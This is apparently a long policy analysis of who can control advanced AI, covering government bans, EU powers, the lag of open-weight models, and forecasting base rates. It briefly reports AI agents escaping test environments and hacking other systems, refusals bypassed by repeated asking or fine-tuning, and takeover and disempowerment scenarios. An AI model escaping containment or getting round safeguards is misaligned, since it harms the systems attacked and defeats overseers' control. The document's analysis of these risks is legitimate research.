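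Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI signed its own contract for AI services on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal would have carried more weight if no other company had a suitable model. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the case as evidence that courts, contracts and competition still matter. But the June order took effect within hours, while the courts spent months on the Pentagon's designation and disagreed with each other.

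#### Other governments

The European Union has chosen a more formal approach. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their availability in the EU or withdraw them from the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned a formal investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, after AI agents from both companies had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission has yet to show how it will use its strongest powers, but it can penalise a company with European customers even if its servers are elsewhere. A developer that only publishes model weights and has no European business would have less to lose, much like 4chan when Britain fined it.

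Restricting hosted access can also drive customers away. Lawfare reports that after the June order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate". Both companies had something to sell, so their statements are weak evidence of what customers did.

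The events of June are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment. People could still turn off a leading model within hours, so nobody had lost control of it in the most literal sense. But Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people used the model, and Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. If the economy came to depend on such models, a government might be able to switch them off but unwilling to accept the economic damage. That would fit the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, though a 19-day interruption can't test a process they expect to take many years.

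### Distribution to users

Most people reach AI through a chatbot's website or app, or through a feature in software they already use. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support new versions of Siri. The deal gives Google a way to reach Apple's customers, much as paying Apple did for its search engine. Companies that control phones and office software can therefore decide which AI most people try first.

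Governments can restrict a model's distribution even when its weights are public. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its latest model, so Italians could still download them or use the model through another company. Few people would go to that trouble, so the firms that provide access matter for open models too. Truth on the Market urges policymakers to pay more attention to those firms because they are often best placed to deal with misuse.

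### The lag between closed and open-weight models

If published weights put AI beyond control, it matters how good the published models are. Researchers usually measure this by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

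Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models did worse when the questions were private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so private questions probably give a fairer comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in computer hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks and almost seven months older on simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

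| What the researchers measured | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| 9 public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| 8 private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure was lower than the 6 to 10 months it had found for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average for general capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The US government's testing centre, CAISI,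 judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. All these comparisons use release dates, so they leave out any better model a company has not released.

### What downloaded weights can do

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without sending any data to its developer, adapt it to new tasks and keep using it after the developer has withdrawn it. They can also remove its safeguards, usually by training it a little more so that it stops refusing harmful requests. AISI's researchers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro without any extra training, by asking again. AISI notes that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or recall the model.

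Such models can already do some of the work of a serious cyberattack. One of AISI's simulated attacks takes 32 steps through a company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model until the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI estimated the cost of a long attempt at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected company. Epoch AI's October study tested GLM-5.3 on real software, the Firefox browser. The model used security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

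Peng's claim therefore holds for skilled people with some money. Governments and companies have perhaps half a year after a hacking capability appears in a closed model before it appears in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Defenders also gain from open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

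The Next Web also reports that the White House's framework does not seem to cover open models so far. American law may make them hard to include. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution would protect. Encryption programs raised a similar question in the 1990s.

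### Copied files and hosted services

Published weights resemble encryption programs and pirated songs because a copy works without further help from the developer. The resemblance to an encryption program is nearly exact for a small model, which runs in private on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

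The largest models are harder to use privately. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry. Even if a user compresses each parameter to half a byte, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Running it at a useful speed takes a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company or a criminal group can buy or rent one, but most individuals will use a hosting company. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks. A government can give orders to these companies, just as it can to Anthropic.

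The scale of use matters even more than the size of the model. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), enough for one long attempt at an attack, cost $46. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the trillion tokens would cost $460,000 a day, or about $168 million a year. An operation of that size needs data centres, a steady supply of electricity and a way to collect money, all of which a government can find. Lawfare makes a similar point about countries that adopt Chinese open-weight models to gain independence. The weights are nearly free but useless without other, far more expensive components, which China also sells.

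Training depends even more on suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. That is about an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, yet the two models have similar scores on Epoch's index (148 and 150). So developers who follow the leaders can catch up with an earlier model using much less computation. But even the smaller training run needed a large data centre full of advanced chips, so individuals cannot train such a model at home unnoticed.

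A model soon falls behind newer ones, unlike a pirated song, which is as good after ten years as on the first day. If every developer stopped publishing weights today, a four-month lag behind closed models would grow to sixteen months after a year, provided closed models kept improving at the same pace. Existing copies would still be useful, and dangerous where defences had not improved, but they would no longer be close to the frontier.

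People who want open-weight models to stay close to the frontier therefore depend on a few developers who choose to publish their weights. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. They could stop publishing, as Meta appears to have done. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own interface.

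The Chinese government could also decide for them. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. These terms favour continued publication, but exporters would still need a licence. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing new weights, though it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

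## How far to discount claims about control of AI

People who make claims about who will control AI seldom attach a probability to them, and surveys only partly make up for this. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a 2026 survey of about 360 people by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. About 54% expected that dozens of states and other developers would be able to build frontier models by 2035, while 46% expected that only two or three would. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A group could split 54 to 46 even if everyone in it were nearly certain, and only 10% of this one chose an answer near the middle of the scale. The question was also about who could build AI, not who could control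 its use.

If a claim has no usable probability, an illustrative 80% can represent a firm believer's confidence in it. Starting all such claims at 80% also makes the corrections easy to compare.

### States cannot control it

This claim most closely matches what Barlow and May predicted, so it gets the 40% base rate from the twelve technologies and a weight of 0.5. Together they lower its probability from 80% to 62%, with a range of 47% to 74%.

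A downloaded model works without a supplier, as an encryption program does, so supporters could argue for a weight of 0.3, which gives 70%. But this applies only to the minority who run their own copies, so it doesn't justify that weight for a claim about society as a whole. The narrower claim that no government can recall a published model needs no discount, because it is already true.

The forecast that many people will have access to advanced AI needs almost no discount. Access predictions for the ten technologies other than the internet scored 8 out of 10, which gives a base rate of 77% after the usual adjustment for a small sample. Adjusting for that base rate lowers an 80% forecast to 79%.

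### Companies or states will control it

For forecasts of central control, the base rate is the opposite one, 60%, and the weight is again 0.5, which lowers an 80% forecast to 71%. The six scored forecasts that control of the internet would grow can be used to check this discount. Their 2026 results would leave an 80% forecast almost unchanged, while their weaker 2006 results would lower it to 67%, so 71% is a reasonable compromise. Supporters of central control could also argue for a weight of 0.3, which would give 75%, because advanced chips come from fewer suppliers than internet equipment ever did. Anyone who accepts that argument should also consider the argument for 0.3 on the other side.

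The 71% applies both to control by a few companies and to control by states, which can both be true at once. Some people mean something stronger by company control. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 75% of respondents expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states. If that means companies will escape government control, it is a version of the claim that states cannot control AI, and a forecast of 80% should fall to 62%.

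The rule does not help in judging the warning that a small group could seize power. The closest stated probability comes from a 2024 question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, titled *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work as well as people can. In January 2025, 55 forecasters put the chance at 10%. Applying the 60% base rate would raise this to 29%, but it is better to keep the 10%, because Bell's control of American telephones is no evidence that a company could acquire an army.

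#### A stated probability for state control

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the most careful forecast of state control, which was made in a three-hour workshop. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms. They assumed that an American project would build it by 2035, and estimated the chance that the US government would lead that project. To count as the leader, the government had to decide when development started and stopped, and acquire the finished model. Strict regulation would not be enough, nor would acquiring a copy afterwards.

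According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the average estimate was 34%. Experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%. Participants' average 90% range was 11% to 61%. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories (14%), followed by a contract with a single company (9%). They gave nationalisation only 4%.

The organisers had also shown participants how often the US government led past projects. A tool that gave equal weight to five groups of technologies put the chance at 59%. Participants barely changed their minds after seeing the data and discussing it. Since they could already take the history into account, a weight of 0.3 on the 59% is enough, which raises their estimate from 34% to 41%.

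Other forecasts of government control vary widely, partly because they define it differently, so they should not be averaged. The workshop paper cites a Metaculus estimate of 13% that a government project would develop transformative AI. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20%. By June 2026, a prediction market that Octagon AI (2026) tracks gave 40% for 2030. A thinly traded market, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, gave 78% for "soft nationalization" of at least one company by 2030. A company would qualify if it had permanent government liaisons inside it and needed a licence for large training runs.

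### Ordinary institutions will cope

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim has only one close match among the scored forecasts, Goldsmith's prediction that existing rules would be adequate for the internet. That prediction earned half a mark, which gives a base rate of 50%, but with a single case the true rate could be almost anything. One case deserves less weight than twelve, so a weight of 0.3 on the base rate is appropriate. This lowers an 80% forecast to 73%, with a range of 47% to 89%.

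We can't use the history of the twelve technologies to estimate how likely AI is to take control from people. None of the twelve could do the work of officials, soldiers and employees, so none could have taken control. For this reason, our figure doesn't count the fact that people and their institutions kept control of all twelve, which would make it much more favourable.

### People will gradually lose control

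The same gap in the evidence leaves no basis for discounting the forecast of gradual disempowerment. With no cases out of twelve, the usual formula would give a base rate of 4%, but that number would be meaningless for the same reason. Forecasters should therefore keep whatever probability they started with and defend it with arguments about jobs, taxes and competition.

Forecasts of catastrophe can't substitute for forecasts about control either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population by 2050 if it advanced rapidly. But people could lose power without dying, and could suffer a catastrophe while their governments remained in charge.

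| Claim | Starting probability | Base rate | Weight | Adjusted probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people will have access | 80%, illustrative | 77% | 0.5 | 79% | 67–91% |
| States cannot control it | 80%, illustrative | 40% | 0.5 | 62% | 47–74% |
| A few companies will control it | 80%, illustrative | 60% | 0.5 | 71% | 58–82% |
| States will control it | 80%, illustrative | 60% | 0.5 | 71% | 58–82% |
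| The US government will lead the first project | 34%, stated | 59% | 0.3 | 41% | 30–53% |
| Ordinary institutions will cope | 80%, illustrative | 50% | 0.3 | 73% | 47–89% |
| People will gradually lose control | Any | None | 0 | Unchanged | None |

The ranges reflect only uncertainty about the base rates, so they are too narrow. The workshop participants' own range of 11% to 61%, for example, is a better guide to their uncertainty. The adjusted figures of 62% and 71% add up to more than 100% because they are corrections of different people's forecasts. Someone who has no view on whether control will be central, and so starts at 50%, would end up at 55% for central control and 45% against it.

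### Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

The discount is based mostly on predictions by internet enthusiasts who expected too much. Many recent AI forecasters have expected too little, at least of AI's capabilities, so the discount may not suit their forecasts.

The clearest example comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some experts and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports their results on the 38 questions with known answers. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

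Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress. Their forecasts were close on several tests of AI ability, but the leading companies' revenue grew to almost twice what they expected.

The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and a later note raised this to about 75%. During 2026, the group moved its forecasts earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow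 down. The main reason for the change was an estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

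| Capability or business forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It happened |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
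| Progress in 2025 compared with *AI 2027* | 100% | About 65%, later revised to 75% |
| AI makes progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | Under 4% | 1.7 times, by the group's estimate |

None of these forecasts is about who will control AI. Someone who underestimates how soon AI will win a mathematics medal could still be overconfident about which government will control it. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks isn't a reason to trust someone's forecast about control.

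Very few forecasts about control of AI have been graded, but two that have been expected too much concentration. *AI 2027* imagined a leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project later put the real lead at two months or less. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fade as secret methods gave American companies a lasting advantage. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked this wrong because the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind.

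The second verdict is debatable. A commenter on the scorecard objected that investors were still pouring money into the leading companies, evidently because they believed the advantage was real. The scorecard's author replied that the essay's argument depended on denying rivals the technology, and that a lead of a few months only delays them. The scorecard left open the essay's prediction that the US government would launch its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

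Broader records suggest that governments are harder to predict than engineers, though the samples are small. The annual State of AI Report (2026) publicly grades its own predictions. Those made from 2018 to 2024 scored 67% on research and industry and 55% on policy and geopolitics, with half marks for partial successes. The second figure is based on only ten predictions.

The evidence therefore supports a smaller discount for forecasters who state a probability and a range, as the workshop participants did and the internet writers rarely did, but not for forecasters merely because they predict central control.

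### Is the internet the right comparison?

Many writers compare AI with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics point out that AI has many ordinary uses, is harder to detect than nuclear weapons and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

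Nuclear history does not support the expectation that power will spread. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, counts nine today. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviewed forecasts from the whole nuclear era and found that most had been too pessimistic. American intelligence analysts tended to focus on which countries could build a bomb, so they overestimated how many would. People who infer from a model's availability for download that every government will lose control of AI may be making a similar mistake.

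The nuclear case is also evidence against control by a single state. Hatz describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Soviet spies had already obtained secrets from the American bomb project despite its heavy security. A company hoping to keep its methods secret for years should expect similar trouble.

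Nuclear weapons resemble the training of advanced AI much more than its use, because building weapons and training models both require scarce equipment that a state can track. But *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials, whereas a model spreads cheaply once someone releases its weights. The nuclear comparison can therefore fail for copies of a model even where it works for chips.

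*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that institutions will have time to adapt to AI. The history of electricity gives less support to the claim that nobody will control AI, because most households have always bought their electricity from a large supplier.

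The choice of comparison matters far more for the claim that the US government will lead the project than for the claim that states cannot control AI. Nuclear weapons and electricity do not quite meet the rule for inclusion among the twelve technologies, but counting both as failures of decentralisation would lower the base rate from 40% to 35%. An 80% forecast that states cannot control AI would then fall to 59% instead of 62%. If only the internet counted, the forecast would fall to 55%. For US government leadership, the base rate varies much more, because in the workshop's data the government had led 78% of very expensive projects but only 23% of notable AI developments.

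### Could control shift faster than the law?

Unlike the internet, which didn't write its own software or plan its own expansion, AI increasingly does research. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the most important changes could take place in months. China's firewall began operating ten years after Gilmore's remark appeared in print, and governments may not have that long with AI.

We can test the objection with the 2006 verdicts, which show how the internet predictions stood after about a decade. The twelve decentralising claims scored 38% then and 25% in 2026. With the 2006 rate, an 80% forecast falls to 61% instead of 55%. So allowing governments less time to respond helps the decentralisers by only about six points.

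When governments know whom to command, they can also act much faster than they did in the 1990s. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the Commerce Department's order. Acting is harder when the government doesn't know what a company has built. Sarma and colleagues describe how AI could speed up research inside a laboratory long before the public sees a product, leaving outsiders with little idea of how far the research had advanced. That would give the company's leaders an advantage that no internet company had in 2006.

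This objection is strongest for the warnings about small groups and gradual loss of control, which the discount does not apply to. It is weaker as a defence of open models. An AI that speeds up research would presumably help those with the most chips, few of whom publish everything they build. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps its weights. That theft would spread the technology further, but it would give it to another state, so the technology would still be under state control.

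### Did the predictions change the outcome?

A prediction can help bring about what it describes, or provoke people into preventing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* bases its criticism of gradual disempowerment on this point. It cites the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and argues that people respond to their interpretation of a technology as well as to the technology itself. It considers it implausible that a society would slowly lose power without noticing and reacting.

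Barlow's claim that states were powerless may have persuaded some officials to leave the internet alone, in which case the decentralising claims mostly failed even though publishing them made them more likely to come true. Or it may have alarmed other governments into acting sooner, in which case the claims would have been more accurate if nobody had published them. Nobody can separate the two effects, because there is no other internet to compare with ours.

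The discount doesn't need to separate them, provided AI forecasts provoke roughly the same mixture of reactions. That is doubtful, because governments now know how the internet turned out, and a forecast that AI will escape their control may prompt them to respond faster. A faster response would make the forecast less likely to come true, so 62% could be too high. Forecasts of state control also carry a risk. The workshop's organisers warned that overconfident talk of an American government project could lead other countries to start their own, which might begin an arms race.

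Gradual disempowerment is the claim most exposed to this problem. The prediction may fail because people take the warning seriously and keep humans in important jobs. A forecaster can reduce the problem by stating the probability with and without a particular policy, such as a rule that people must make certain government decisions.

### Can a few uncontrolled copies still do great harm?

The discount has no bearing on whether a small number of people could escape control of AI, because the predictions were scored on whether most people could escape control. That made sense for piracy, since a few pirates cost the music industry little. A few people with a dangerous AI model could do far more damage.

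Suppose 10 million people use a model, 99% of them through a company that monitors them and the other 100,000 by running their own copies. Under the rules used to score the internet predictions, control has clearly succeeded. But if each person running a copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% a year.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that altered copies of open-weight models pose risks that existing regulations cannot contain. This is a good reason to worry about what developers publish, but not to raise the probability that states will be unable to control AI in general, because a state can supervise nearly everyone and still fail to prevent an attack. A disaster might even increase the state's control. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, more than 60% of respondents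 expected a serious AI accident to concentrate the ability to build frontier models.

Forecasts of harm should not be discounted along with claims about control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure. A company could be in full control of a system that made such an error.

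### Five questions to settle by the end of 2029

Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts for anyone to measure calibration. The questions below would add some about control of AI. Forecasters should record a probability for each question before the end of January 2027, and two people with no stake in the answers should independently resolve the questions on 31 December 2029.

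1. After a government bans an open-weight model, can ordinary people still use it easily? Count every order between 1 February 2027 and 30 June 2029 in which one of the world's twenty largest economies bans a named open-weight model nationwide. Six months after each order, a tester there tries to use the model on a home connection without a VPN, either through an app in Apple's or Google's national store or on one of the country's 1,000 most visited websites. The answer is yes if the tester succeeds in more than half of the cases. If there are no bans, the question is void. A yes would support the claim that states cannot control AI.

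2. Will a company keep a leading model from the public for a year? The answer is yes if, between 1 February 2027 and 31 December 2029, a company uses a model itself, or shares it with fewer than 100 outside organisations, for at least 12 months in a row without offering it to the public. The company or a government testing institute must also have stated that the model was better than every public model at hacking or AI research when that period began. A yes would support the warnings about small groups.

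3. Will a major government block a release? The answer is yes if, between 1 February 2027 and 31 December 2029, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union issues a legally binding order that delays or forbids the first public release of a named model on safety or security grounds. Voluntary agreements don't count, and neither do orders about models already on the market, such as the one to Anthropic in June 2026. On a similar question, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, which the discount would raise to 55%. A yes would support the claim of state control.

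4. Will the United States put its power to withdraw AI models into law? The answer is yes if, on 31 December 2029, a federal statute is in force that sets out when the government may suspend or withdraw an AI model and lets the developer appeal to a court. General export laws don't count. A yes would support the claim that ordinary institutions will cope.

5. Will governments become less dependent on taxing people's work? Personal income tax, social security contributions and payroll taxes together provide about half of the tax revenue of OECD countries. The answer is yes if the OECD's latest figures show that their average share was at least three percentage points lower in 2027 than in 2024. A yes would be early evidence for gradual disempowerment, which predicts that governments will need people less as taxpayers. A no would be weak evidence against it, because Kulveit and colleagues expect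 the process to take much longer than three years.
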